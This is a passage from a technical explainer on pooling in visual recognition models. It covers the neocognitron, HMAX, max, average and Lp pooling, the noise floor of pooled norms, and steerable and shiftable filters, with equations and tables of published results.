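Models of this kind don't always produce complex cells. Köster and Hyvärinen compare their results with a 2005 model by Karklin and Lewicki, which learned to pool a fixed set of filters. About half of its units pooled a large fraction of all the filters. These units described broad properties of a patch instead of pooling filters with a common orientation and stripe width.

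## Why do recognition hierarchies alternate filtering and pooling?

The units described so far respond to an edge or a patch of stripes and tolerate small shifts. To recognize a handwritten digit, a system has to tolerate larger shifts and changes in size and shape, and still tell a 2 from a 5. The engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network for this by stacking Hubel and Wiesel's arrangement several times. In each pair of layers, cells in the first layer match patterns, and cells in the second pool over nearby matches and pass the result to the next pair.

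### The neocognitron

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) calls the matching cells S-cells, because they resemble simple cells, and the pooling cells C-cells, because they resemble complex cells. The S-cells in a layer form planes. The cells in a plane share the same weights but receive different parts of the input, so a plane is one filter copied to every position.

An S-cell adds up its weighted inputs to get an excitation $e$. It also receives an inhibition $h$, which is proportional to the root mean square of the same inputs. Its output is proportional to

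$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{1+e}{1+h} - 1\right) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{e-h}{1+h}\right).$$

The inhibition is a weighted norm. An energy unit outputs the norm, but an S-cell uses it to cancel the strength of the input. Doubling the input doubles both $e$ and $h$, so whether $e$ exceeds $h$ depends only on the angle between the input and the pattern the cell has learned. With Fukushima's settings, that angle must be below about 37 degrees in the first stage and 53 degrees in later stages.

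A C-cell in the first two stages takes input from a 5 by 5 block of S-cells in one plane. It adds their outputs, weighting the center most, and after some inhibition passes the total $x$ through $x/(0.5 + x)$. A total of 1 gives 0.67 and a total of 2 gives 0.8, so one active S-cell is enough for a strong response and further ones add little. If the pattern shifts slightly, a different S-cell in the block fires and the C-cell stays on. Fukushima (2013) describes this operation as blurring.

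Only the S-cells learn, and they learn without labels. For each training pattern, the most active S-cells strengthen their connections to active inputs, and the other cells in their planes get the same change.

### Tracing a 2 through the network

On a calculator display, a 2 and a 5 consist of the same strokes in different places. Suppose the digits are four pixels wide and eight pixels tall. A simplified neocognitron has one S-plane for horizontal strokes and one for vertical strokes. For a 2, the vertical plane is active at the upper right and the lower left. Each C-cell pools over S-cells up to one pixel away, so it tolerates a shift of one pixel.

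In the second stage, each S-cell detects a corner, a horizontal and a vertical stroke in a particular arrangement. The ┐ plane is active at the top right of the 2, where the top stroke meets the upper vertical one. This stage's C-cells pool over corners up to two pixels away. The tolerances of the two stages add up, so the same C-cell stays on when the whole digit shifts by up to three pixels. But within a corner, each stroke can still be only one pixel out of place.

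| | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal strokes | 3 | 3 |
| Vertical strokes | 2 | 2 |
| Corners, following the line from the top | ┐ ┘ ┌ └ | ┌ └ ┐ ┘ |

If the network pooled the strokes over the whole image after the first stage, it would get the same result for the 2 and the 5. Pooling the corners over the whole image would also fail, because each digit has one corner of each kind. The digits differ only in where the corners are. The ┐ is at the top of the 2 but four pixels lower in the 5, which is beyond the three-pixel tolerance, so a third-stage S-cell can tell them apart. The network can discard the exact positions of the strokes once it has used them to find the corners, but it must keep the rough positions of the corners for one more stage.

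Matching the parts separately also helps with distorted digits, since the top and bottom of a digit can shift by different amounts. In Fukushima's example, the S-cell that detects the letter A stops responding if the peak and the two junctions below it move too far relative to each other.

Fukushima simulated a network with a 16 by 16 input, three pairs of layers and 24 planes per layer. Each C-cell in the last layer covered the whole input. After each digit from 0 to 4 had been presented 20 times at random positions, each one activated its own cell in the last layer wherever it appeared. The network could also learn all ten digits, but only with carefully chosen settings and training, and he thought that 24 planes were too few. He shows examples of distorted digits that the network recognized but gives no error rate.

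### HMAX and the paperclip cells

In 1999 Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio built a similar hierarchy, HMAX, to explain recordings from monkeys. According to the Laboratory for Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, the name stands for "Hierarchical Model and X" and comes from a commentary by Mike Tarr.

The recordings came from the inferotemporal cortex. This is the last area in the ventral stream, a chain of visual areas that starts at V1 and is important for recognizing objects. In *Shape representation in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys*, Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio trained two monkeys to recognize computer-generated objects, many of which looked like bent paperclips. Of the 970 cells they recorded, 61 responded selectively to one or two views of an object, and their responses weakened as the object rotated away from those views. Of the nine such cells tested for changes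 in size and position, six tolerated only changes in size and three tolerated both.

HMAX alternates S units, which match templates, with C units, which take a maximum. Serre, Oliva and Poggio (2007), in *A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization*, give the two operations in a later version as

$$y_S = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (w_j - x_j)^2\right), \qquad y_C = \max_j x_j.$$

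An S unit's output is 1 when its inputs $x$ exactly match its template $w$, and falls as the mismatch grows, with $\sigma$ setting how fast. The first layer instead uses oriented filters like those of simple cells. A C unit in the next layer pools filters with the same orientation and two opposite phases, at slightly different positions and sizes. Later S units combine different features, and later C units pool copies of the same feature.

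Riesenhuber and Poggio tuned 21 model units to different paperclips and compared them with the recorded cells. On average, the model units tolerated about 31 degrees of rotation, 4.6 degrees of visual angle in position and a fourfold change in size. The cells tolerated about 42 degrees of rotation, 4 degrees in position and a fourfold change in size. The gap in rotation may be smaller than it looks, because the objects rocked back and forth by 15 degrees during the monkeys' training. The model and the cells agree well on position and size, but nine cells are a small sample on which to base a model.

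### Why take the maximum?

Riesenhuber and Poggio chose the maximum over the sum because a receptive field usually contains more than one thing. Suppose a C unit pools four S units, each of which detects a vertical bar in a different place. A bar alone produces an output of 1.0 in one S unit and zero in the others. Clutter that slightly resembles a bar in the other three places raises each of their outputs to 0.4.

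| Input | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Bar alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clutter alone | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Bar and clutter | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The sum is larger for the clutter than for the bar, so a high value doesn't show that there is a bar. The maximum depends only on the best match, so adding clutter to the bar doesn't change it. A sum of squares is larger for the bar (1.0) than for the clutter (0.48), but it still rises to 1.48 when both are present. Sums also grow with the size of the object, even if each unit tolerates changes in size, because a larger object activates more of the units in a pool.

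The argument requires the object to match the template better than the clutter does, since otherwise the maximum comes from the background. It also applies mainly to early stages, where different inputs to a pool may respond to different objects. For units so specific that they respond to only one object, Riesenhuber and Poggio prefer a weighted sum, which can interpolate between known views.

Taking the maximum was also not enough on its own. In a version with ten features in the last C layer, adding a second paperclip to the image reduced correct recognition to 40%. Correct recognition with two paperclips was 90% in a version with 256 features, where each paperclip unit used only the 40 features that its own paperclip activated most strongly.

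The larger set of features also helps distinguish different arrangements of the same parts. The last C layer pools each feature over the whole image, so it couldn't distinguish the 2 from the 5 if its features were single corners, but it could if each feature covered several neighboring parts. In simulations with the larger set, responses dropped steeply when Riesenhuber and Poggio cut the image into tiles and shuffled them. But in a later test by other researchers, HMAX units responded about as strongly to scrambled faces as to intact ones, so the features don't always preserve the arrangement.

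### How a C unit differs from an energy unit

Unlike the energy, a maximum depends on which filters form the basis. The projections (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have norm 5, but the larger coordinate is 4 in the first and 5 in the second.

A C unit pools over copies of one pattern at many positions and sizes, and these copies need not form a linear subspace. A subspace that contains two patterns also contains their average. The average of a bar on the left and a bar on the right is a pattern of two faint bars, which is not a copy of the original bar at any position.

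Replacing the copies with the smallest subspace that contains them all wouldn't work well either. Enough shifted and resized copies of a Gabor filter can span most of the dimensions of an image patch, and a subspace that large would not be selective, as with Kohonen's units. A C unit can pool over as many copies and remain selective because at least one of them has to match well by itself. In later layers, the S units are nonlinear functions of the image, so the C units there don't pool over linear filters.

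The two kinds of unit also discard different information. An energy unit discards the angle of a projection, while a maximum unit discards the weaker matches and which copy matched best, and therefore the feature's position and size. Critics of pooling object to this loss of pose.

### Animals in a fiftieth of a second

Serre and colleagues compared HMAX with people at detecting animals in 1,200 grayscale photographs, half of which contained one. The 24 observers saw each photograph for 20 milliseconds, then a blank screen for 30 milliseconds, then a noise pattern. The noise was meant to interrupt feedback from higher visual areas to lower ones, because the model has no feedback. The model's middle layers had learned their features from unlabeled natural images, and only the top was trained to detect animals.

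The observers were right about 80% of the time and the model 82%. The same images tended to be difficult for both. The correlation between how often the observers and the model labeled an image as an animal was 0.84 when the animal's body filled the picture, 0.71 for heads and for animals at a medium distance, and 0.60 for distant animals.

The model matches people only when they view the photograph very briefly. When the noise came more than 80 milliseconds after the photograph appeared, or not at all, people did better than the model. The model also got noticeably worse as clutter increased, even though it pools by taking the maximum. Serre and colleagues suggest that feedback helps people with cluttered scenes, but they leave open whether it explains why people do better with longer viewing.

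Other tests show that models and people can reach similar accuracy by different methods. In *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category*, HMAX was the best of four models at rapid categorization, but it classified scenes better than objects, whereas people did the reverse. Eberhardt, Cader and Serre (2016) compared people with deep networks and concluded that people may rely on features of intermediate complexity in such tasks, simpler than the networks' most complex ones.

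### What convolutional networks kept

A convolutional network also copies each filter to every position. LeNet, a 1998 network for reading documents, had local receptive fields, shared weights and layers that reduced the resolution, as *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) recounts. Unlike the neocognitron, it learned all its layers together, from errors at the output. Later networks often used max pooling, which is close to what a C unit does, but most did not pool over sizes. The documentation for *PyTorch implementation of HMAX* notes that S and C units correspond almost directly to standard convolution and max-pooling layers, but that the multiple sizes need separate layers running in parallel.

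Many networks then dropped most of the max pooling as well. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, has one max-pooling layer near the input. After that, it lowers the resolution by applying some filters only at every second position, and it averages over the whole image at the end. Vision transformers don't have local receptive fields. They use attention to combine information from the whole image (Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues, 2026, *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*).

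Trained networks are far better at recognizing objects than the original HMAX. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's outputs to sort photographs into 100 categories. The classifier was right 13.7% of the time with HMAX and about 70% with a ResNet-50 that had learned from first-person video. Pant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) write in *HMAX Strikes Back* that deep networks also fit recordings from the visual cortex better. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of pooling, because the networks also learned their filters by modern methods.

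In *Beyond neural predictivity*, Rodríguez, Yu and colleagues make a fairer comparison by giving HMAX learned filters, more layers and modern training. The new version was about as accurate as standard convolutional networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and predicted responses in the inferotemporal cortex about as well. When the researchers trained the models on objects at one size and tested them at others, over a range of about a factor of two, the accuracy of the standard networks fell sharply, while that of HMAX remained stable. HMAX also matched people at recognizing unfamiliar Korean letters at a new size after seeing one example.

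Neurons in V4, an area in the middle of the ventral stream, respond to the curvature of an outline relative to the size of the shape. Rodríguez and colleagues measured how much this tuning changed with size in each model, where zero means no change. The score was 0.08 for HMAX, 0.75 for the best layer of a ResNet-18 and 0.16 for the best layer of a vision transformer. The transformer has no built-in pooling over sizes, so its low score suggests that a network can acquire much of its tolerance to size in other ways. However, its pattern of tuning differed significantly from that of monkey V4 neurons.

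Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) note in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* that many models trained on natural images come to resemble the brain, for reasons that are poorly understood. To separate the possible causes, they trained vision transformers with different architectures, training methods and data.

The results for the modern HMAX support pooling over neighboring sizes, but not specifically taking the maximum, which Rodríguez and colleagues replaced with a smoother operation. They also trained HMAX with an extra objective that rewarded similar responses at neighboring sizes, so some of its advantage may come from that objective instead of the pooling.

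## How do sum-of-squares, Lp and max pooling differ?

The root sum of squares in the energy model and the maximum in HMAX are two settings of one formula. For filter outputs $z_1, \dots, z_b$ and an exponent $p \ge 1$, the $L_p$ norm is

$$\|z\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{b} |z_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

*Learned-Norm Pooling for Deep Feedforward and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Gulcehre, Cho and colleagues, 2013) divides the sum by $b$ before taking the root, so $p = 1$ gives the average absolute output and $p = 2$ gives the root mean square. For a pool of fixed size, the division only multiplies the result by a constant.

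As $p$ grows, the $L_p$ norm approaches the largest absolute output, $m$. The sum of the $p$-th powers of the $b$ absolute outputs lies between $m^p$ and $b\,m^p$, so the norm lies between $m$ and $b^{1/p}m$. For 16 filters, the factor $b^{1/p}$ is 4 at $p = 2$, 2 at $p = 4$ and about 1.19 at $p = 16$.

For the projection (3, 4), the result falls from 7 at $p = 1$ to 5 at $p = 2$, 4.28 at $p = 4$ and 4 for the maximum. *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Representations in Hierarchical Architectures* (2013) treats the average, the energy and the maximum as different summaries of the same set of filter outputs, each containing part of the information. Two summaries together can reveal more than either alone. If the squares of two outputs sum to 25 and their fourth powers sum to 337, their absolute values must be 3 and 4, though the signs and the order remain unknown. With enough pools, it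 may be possible to recover the input, and *Signal Recovery from Pooling Representations* (2013) gives conditions for this.

### Only p = 2 ignores the choice of basis

Take a projection of length 1 that lies along the first axis of an orthonormal basis. Its coordinates are (1, 0, ..., 0), so its $L_p$ norm is 1 for every $p$. Now turn the first two axes by 45 degrees. The image and the subspace are the same as before, but the first two coordinates both have absolute value $1/\sqrt{2}$, and

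$$\|z\|_p = \left(2 \cdot 2^{-p/2}\right)^{1/p} = 2^{1/p - 1/2}.$$

This equals 1 only if $p = 2$. The sum of absolute values rises to 1.41, and the maximum falls to 0.71. Every exponent other than 2 therefore gives a different value after this rotation, while $p = 2$ gives the same value after any rotation, because rotating the basis never changes a projection's length. The $L_2$ norm is the only one in the family that depends on the subspace and not on the particular filters chosen to span it.

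The basis has a larger effect in higher dimensions. For a projection of length 1 in $b$ dimensions, the $L_p$ norm can be anywhere between 1 and $b^{1/p - 1/2}$. In a block of 16 coordinates, the maximum absolute value can be as low as 0.25 and the sum of absolute values as high as 4, depending only on how the axes lie relative to the projection.

This holds only for orthonormal filters. Gulcehre and colleagues allow non-orthogonal filters and point out that inputs with equal $L_2$ output then form an ellipse instead of a circle.

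Dependence on the choice of filters can be acceptable when each filter is meaningful by itself, as in HMAX, where each filter in a pool is a copy of a template at its own position. The argument for $p = 2$ applies when the axes are arbitrary. They seem to be arbitrary within the subspaces that ISA learns, where squaring also fitted natural images best.

### Phase ripple

A quadrature pair responds to a grating at phase $\varphi$ with the outputs $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$. The $L_2$ norm is 1 at every phase. The $L_4$ norm is 1 when the grating matches one of the filters, but at 45 degrees it falls to $(0.25 + 0.25)^{1/4}$, or 0.84. The maximum absolute output falls to 0.71 at the same phase. The $L_4$ norm and the maximum each dip four times as the grating slides through a full cycle.

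More filters can reduce the ripple. With four filters evenly spaced over 180 degrees of phase, no grating is more than 22.5 degrees from the nearest filter or its negative, so the maximum never falls below $\cos 22.5°$, or 0.92. The table gives the lowest response as a share of the highest.

| Filters over 180° | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_4$ | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
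| 4 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The $L_4$ norm becomes exactly constant once there are three or more evenly spaced filters. All the filters lie in one plane, so the extra ones add no information about the image, but they make the pooling rule less sensitive to where the axes are. A complex cell that takes a maximum over many simple cells could therefore be nearly as insensitive to phase as an energy unit. A plane needs few filters, but the number needed to cover every direction equally closely grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions, whereas the $L_2$ norm needs only one filter per dimension.

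Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015), in *Geodesics of learned representations*, compared max and $L_2$ pooling in VGG, a 16-layer object-recognition network. They took two copies of a picture, one shifted by 8 pixels, and searched for the series of in-between images that takes the shortest path through the network's activations. If the network represents shifts smoothly, the middle image should show the picture shifted halfway. With VGG's usual max pooling, the middle image looked like the two end images superimposed. With $L_2$ pooling, the picture moved across almost as it should, and the results were also good for a 4-degree rotation and a 10% zoom.

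The exponent may not explain all of the improvement, because the window size changed too. VGG takes its maximum over 2 by 2 blocks, while the replacement blurred the squares over a 6 by 6 window to avoid the errors that come from sampling a pattern too coarsely. Hénaff and Simoncelli also didn't retrain the network, so the experiment doesn't show whether $L_2$ pooling would help it recognize objects.

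### Square pooling with random filters

Pooling the squares of unrelated random filters doesn't produce a selective unit, but pooling copies of one random filter at many positions can, as Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, prove. They consider a unit that applies a filter at every position in a patch, wrapping around at the edges, and adds up the squared outputs. In terms of sinusoids, the total is proportional to

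$$\sum_k |F_k|^2\,|X_k|^2,$$

where $|F_k|$ and $|X_k|$ are the amplitudes of the filter and the patch at frequency $k$. If the patch has a fixed total energy, the sum is largest when all of that energy is at the frequency where the filter's amplitude is greatest. The best input is therefore a single sinusoid. Its phase can be anything, because only amplitudes appear in the formula. Without the wraparound, a sinusoid is still nearly optimal when the patch is large compared with the filter.

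The theorem gives the best input but not how much weaker the response to the next best input is. A random filter may have several frequencies of similar amplitude, and the unit would then respond to all of them about equally.

Saxe and colleagues tested such networks on grayscale versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. A linear classifier labeled 28.2% of the images correctly from raw pixels, 53.2% from the outputs of the best network with random filters, and 59.5% from the outputs of the best trained network. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, a network with 48 random filters reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 96.1% for a similar network with trained filters. So filtering and pooling account for much of the accuracy even when the filters are untrained.

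The frequency selectivity in the theorem probably explains only a small part of this. When Saxe and colleagues used a different random filter at every position, which breaks the theorem's main condition, accuracy fell by an average of just 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on NORB. They didn't compare squaring with other exponents.

### Rare features and large pools

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition*, Boureau, Ponce and LeCun (2010) study when the average or the maximum better separates two classes of image. In their simplest model, a feature is present at each of $P$ locations independently with probability $\alpha$. The average then has mean $\alpha$ and variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/P$. The maximum is 1 if the feature appears anywhere, which happens with probability $1 - (1-\alpha)^P$.

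They measure separation as the difference between the two classes' means divided by the sum of their standard deviations. The table applies their formulas to one feature that is rare in both classes and another that is common in both.

| Chance of the feature per location | Locations pooled | Separation by maximum | Separation by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.01% | 100 | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| 1% or 0.01% | 500 | 3.19 | 2.02 |
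| 1% or 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.76 | 9.04 |
| 40% or 20% | 20 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

With 500 locations, the rare feature almost always appears somewhere in an image of the first class and rarely in an image of the second, so the maximum separates the classes well. With 10,000 locations, it usually appears in images of both classes, so the maximum is usually 1 for both. The average keeps improving with more locations because its variance shrinks. In real images, nearby locations are strongly correlated, so extra locations help less than they do in the model.

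Boureau and colleagues checked the predictions by sorting image patches into 256 types and pooling each type over 1,024 locations. On 15 kinds of scene, a linear classifier was right 69.8% of the time with averages and 63.5% with maxima. On Caltech-101, a collection of about a hundred object categories, the scores were 32.4% and 31.7%. Replacing the measured average $\alpha$ with $1 - (1-\alpha)^P$, where $P = 256$, raised accuracy to 72.6% for scenes and 42.0% for objects. This function rises quickly and then levels off, much like the output of Fukushima's C-cells.

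When the features were graded instead of all-or-nothing, the maximum did better than the average on the objects. On the scenes, the two were about equal with the largest set of features. The simple model doesn't explain the advantage on objects. Boureau and colleagues suggest that images of the same class vary in how many locations have no activity at all, and that this variation affects the average more than the maximum.

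### Choosing the exponent from data

Since either end of the scale can work best, an intermediate exponent might be a safer choice. Sermanet, Chintala and LeCun (2012), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to House Numbers Digit Classification*, tried eight exponents in a network that reads digits from street photographs. Avoiding the two extremes, average and max pooling, mattered far more than the exact exponent. On 6,000 validation images, the error was 5.62% for $p = 2$, 5.64% for $p = 4$ and 5.61% for $p = 12$, but 7.57% for max pooling. The difference between $p = 2$ and $p = 12$ is less than one image. On the test set, accuracy was 90.75% with average pooling, 94.33% with $L_2$ and 94.85% with $L_4$.

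Gulcehre and colleagues trained each unit's exponent by gradient descent, together with its filters. The exponents started near 3. In networks with one layer of these units, their average after training was 3.44 on the MNIST digits, 2.04 on photographs of faces and 5.81 on Pentomino, a set of images of block shapes. Gulcehre and colleagues conclude that the best exponent depends on the data. It probably depends on the network too, because the average was only 2.16 in another set of five networks trained on MNIST.

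Learning the exponent brought little benefit on the faces. The test error was about 21% with $p$ fixed at 2 and 20.75% with learned exponents. The learned values were very close to 2, so a large gain would have been surprising. Learned exponents helped more on an artificial task with a boundary that curves more in some places than in others. With only two units, none of ten networks with $p = 2$ fitted the training data perfectly, while at least one with learned exponents did.

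Radenović, Tolias and Chum (2017), in *Fine-tuning CNN Image Retrieval with No Human Annotation*, found a similar pattern in image retrieval, where a program searches a photo collection for the building in a given picture. They pooled each of the network's feature maps over the whole image. A feature map records how strongly a filter responds at each position. The scores below are mean average precision, which is higher when matching photos rank nearer the top.

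| Pooling | Oxford buildings | Paris buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 61.2 | 70.8 |
| Maximum | 62.2 | 68.9 |
| $p = 3$, fixed | 67.9 | 74.8 |
| One learned exponent, $p = 2.32$ | 67.7 | 75.5 |
| A learned exponent for each feature map | 66.3 | 74.0 |

A single fixed exponent did about as well as a learned one, and using a separate exponent for each feature map gave slightly worse results. Radenović and colleagues think the extra exponents made training harder.

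Despite these results, $L_p$ pooling did not become standard in image classification networks. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, which lowers the resolution between its stages with separate layers of learned 2 by 2 filters. These layers compute learned weighted sums instead of applying a fixed pooling rule. ConvNeXt then averages over the whole image at the end. Its successor, ConvNeXtV2, keeps this design, and *Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning for Domain-specific Gastrointestinal Disease Recognition* (2026) uses ConvNeXtV2 for medical images. ConvNeXtV2 does compute the $L_2$ norm of each feature map, but it uses the norm to rescale the map rather than replace it.

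Larger exponents remained useful in image retrieval. *MultiGrain* (2019) explains that this task suffers more from clutter, and that an exponent above 1 emphasizes the most prominent parts of an image. *Group Generalized Mean Pooling for Vision Transformer* (2022) reports that both the maximum and an $L_p$ mean outperformed the average in retrieving pictures of birds, cars and products.

### The noise floor of a pooled norm

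Squaring has a cost when the outputs are noisy, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. Suppose that each of $b$ orthonormal coordinates has independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If the true projection is $s$, the average energy is

$$E\big[\|s + n\|^2\big] = \|s\|^2 + b\sigma^2.$$

With no signal, the average energy is still $b\sigma^2$, so a unit with a larger subspace looks more active just because of its size. Its energy also fluctuates more, with a standard deviation of $\sigma^2\sqrt{2b}$ when there is no signal. The table shows the effect for Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 1$. The last column gives the average energy added by a signal of length 2, divided by that standard deviation.

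| Dimensions | Average energy, noise only | Average norm, noise only | Effect of a signal of length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 16 | 3.94 | 0.7 |

Noise alone is therefore more likely to exceed a fixed threshold in a larger subspace. It gives a norm above 3 about 1% of the time in two dimensions and 91% in sixteen. Dividing the energy by $b$ makes the average noise energy the same for every subspace size, but it shrinks the signal's energy by the same factor, so a weak signal is no easier to detect.

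The maximum also has a noise floor, but a lower one. For 16 coordinates of pure noise, the largest absolute value is above 2.03 half the time, compared with an average norm of 3.94. As Boureau and colleagues note, the expected maximum of Gaussian samples grows only like $\sigma\sqrt{2\log b}$, while the norm grows like $\sigma\sqrt{b}$. This favors the maximum if the signal lies along one of the filters. But if a signal of length 4 is spread evenly over all 16 coordinates, it adds 1 to each. This may hardly change the maximum, but it doubles the average energy from 16 to 32.

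This problem occurs in magnetic resonance imaging. *Influence of Noise Correction on Intra- and Inter-Subject Variability of Quantitative Metrics* (André, Grinberg and colleagues, 2014) reports data from a scanner with eight coils, each of which recorded a complex number. The image showed the root sum of squares of the resulting 16 coordinates, and the floor was 3.94 times the noise in one coordinate, as in the last row of the table. The method tracks how the signal fades as the scan becomes more sensitive to the movement of water in the brain. Near the floor the signal seems to stop fading, which makes the tissue look more complex than it is.

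One of their corrections subtracts the expected noise energy from the measured energy and sets any negative result to zero. Another uses a table of the average norm for each true signal strength. Both reduced the spurious differences between scans of the same person and between 25 volunteers. Both corrections need a good estimate of $\sigma$, which André and colleagues got from scans with the transmitter turned off or from the empty background of an image. For a subspace in a neural network, the floor is the sum of the variances of unrelated activity along its axes, and there may be no equally simple way to measure that activity alone.

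## When is position inside a subspace a meaningful variable?

Every pooling rule so far reduces a group of filter outputs to one number. For some subspaces, the outputs also contain a second measurement that is easy to interpret. An example is the orientation-invariant subspace that ISA could have learned, which is spanned by the horizontal and vertical derivatives of a smooth, round blob. The length of an image's projection onto this subspace gives the strength of an edge, and the projection's angle gives the edge's orientation. *The design and use of steerable filters* (Freeman and Adelson, 1991) develops the general method behind this example.

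### Steering an edge detector

Take the blob to be a Gaussian, $G = e^{-(x^2+y^2)}$. Its derivatives along the two axes are

$$G_0 = -2x\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)}, \qquad G_{90} = -2y\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)}.$$

Each has a positive region next to a negative one, so $G_0$ responds to vertical edges and $G_{90}$ to horizontal ones. To turn $G_0$ by an angle $\theta$, replace $x$ with $x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta$. The exponential stays the same, because a rotation doesn't change a point's distance from the center. The result is

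$$G_\theta = -2(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta)\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)} = \cos\theta\, G_0 + \sin\theta\, G_{90}.$$

The filter at any angle is therefore a weighted sum of two fixed filters. Freeman and Adelson call such filters steerable. Filtering is linear, so the outputs follow the same rule, $R_\theta = \cos\theta\, R_0 + \sin\theta\, R_{90}$. A program can filter the image once with each fixed filter and then calculate the output at any other angle from those two outputs.

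Suppose that the two outputs at some point are 3 and 4. Then

$$R_\theta = 3\cos\theta + 4\sin\theta = 5\cos(\theta - 53°).$$

For the projection (3, 4), the output is 5 at 53 degrees, 4.6 at 30 degrees and zero at 143 degrees. Brightness rises fastest in the 53-degree direction, and the edge runs at right angles to it. The norm, 5, is the strength of the edge, and the angle gives its orientation and which side is brighter. For a quadrature pair, the angle of the same projection would give the position of a grating's stripes, because the angle's meaning depends on how the filters in the subspace are related.

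These two filters detect edges, but both output zero at the center of a thin line. To detect lines as well, *Steerable Filters and Local Analysis of Image Structure* (Freeman, 1992) pairs the second derivative of the Gaussian with an approximate quadrature partner. Seven basis filters, three for the derivative and four for its partner, are enough to produce a filter of any orientation and phase.

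### How many basis filters?

To count the basis filters that a filter needs, follow its weights around a circle about its center and write them as a sum of waves in the polar angle $\phi$:

$$f(r,\phi) = \sum_n a_n(r)\,e^{in\phi}.$$

The whole number $n$ is the angular frequency, or the number of cycles per turn. Positive and negative values count separately, so a cosine has two terms. Freeman and Adelson proved that the smallest number of basis filters that can steer $f$ equals the number of nonzero terms in this sum.

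Rotating the filter by $\theta$ multiplies term $n$ by $e^{-in\theta}$ and leaves its pattern unchanged. The rotated filter is therefore a weighted sum of fixed patterns, one per term, with weights that depend on $\theta$. Fewer patterns won't work, because none of the factors $e^{-in\theta}$ is a weighted sum of the others.

| Filter | Variation around a circle | Nonzero terms | Basis filters |
|---|---|---|---|
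| Round blob | constant | 0 | 1 |
| First derivative of a Gaussian | $\cos\phi$ | −1, 1 | 2 |
| Second derivative | a constant plus a multiple of $\cos 2\phi$ | −2, 0, 2 | 3 |
| A more narrowly tuned edge filter | $\cos^3\phi$ | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 4 |

The basis filters can be rotated copies of the filter itself. For the second derivative, the filter at angle $\theta$ is a weighted sum of copies at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, where the copy at $\theta_j$ has weight $\tfrac13\big(1 + 2\cos 2(\theta-\theta_j)\big)$. A filter at 90 degrees is then −⅓ of the first copy plus ⅔ of each of the others.

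### Filters that steer only approximately

Perona (1995), in *Deformable kernels for early vision*, proved the converse, that only filters with finitely many angular frequencies can be steered exactly. This excludes many useful filters. For example, an elongated filter can distinguish nearby orientations better than a round one, but the elongated filters that Perona used for edge detection have infinitely many angular frequencies.

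Perona's solution was to find the best approximation with a fixed number of basis filters. Imagine a table with a row for every rotated copy of the filter and a column for every pixel. Singular value decomposition writes this table as a sum,

$$F_\theta(x) = \sum_i \sigma_i\, b_i(\theta)\, a_i(x),$$

where each $a_i$ is a fixed pattern, $b_i$ is its weight at each angle, and the sizes $\sigma_i$ decrease. Keeping the first $n$ terms gives the smallest squared error that any $n$ patterns can achieve. For rotations, the terms turn out to be the angular frequencies again, with the strongest first, but the method also works for other transformations.

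Perona tried it on second-derivative filters, each combined with its quadrature partner, and stretched them by different amounts. The tuning width here is the half-width of the peak in the similarity between a filter and its rotated copies.

| Length relative to width | Tuning width | Terms for 10% error | Terms for 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 60° | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | about 35° | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | about 20° | 10 | 12 |

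Narrower tuning therefore requires a larger subspace. The error is the same at every angle, so the approximation doesn't favor any orientation.

### Shifts and changes of scale

In *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms* (1992), Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues extend steering to position and scale. They call a set of filters shiftable in position if its outputs at a fixed set of positions determine the output at every position in between. They prove that, for evenly spaced positions, this holds if and only if the energy (the sum of the squared outputs) of every input stays constant as the input shifts. Checking whether the energy is constant therefore also tests whether the filters span every shifted version of themselves.

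A sine and cosine of the same frequency pass this test, but standard wavelet transforms, which describe a signal with filters at several positions and scales, generally fail it. When Simoncelli and colleagues took a signal with only one nonzero wavelet output and shifted it by one sample, the energy spread across many outputs in several frequency bands.

The wavelets fail because they keep only as many outputs as the signal has samples. Freeman describes an alternative, the steerable pyramid, that is shiftable in position and orientation but keeps 5⅓ outputs per pixel. The extra outputs can be worth keeping. In one noise-removal test, the pyramid raised a picture's signal-to-noise ratio from 12.4 to 23.0 decibels, compared with 19.2 for a standard Wiener filter.

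Scale is harder to handle than rotation. Zooming never brings a pattern back to where it started, so no finite set of filters can cover every scale. Perona restricted the range of scales to a factor of eight. For the most elongated filter in the table, covering every orientation and scale in that range took 128 filters with an error of 2.5%, or about 32 with an error of around 10%.

### Transformations as rotations of a subspace

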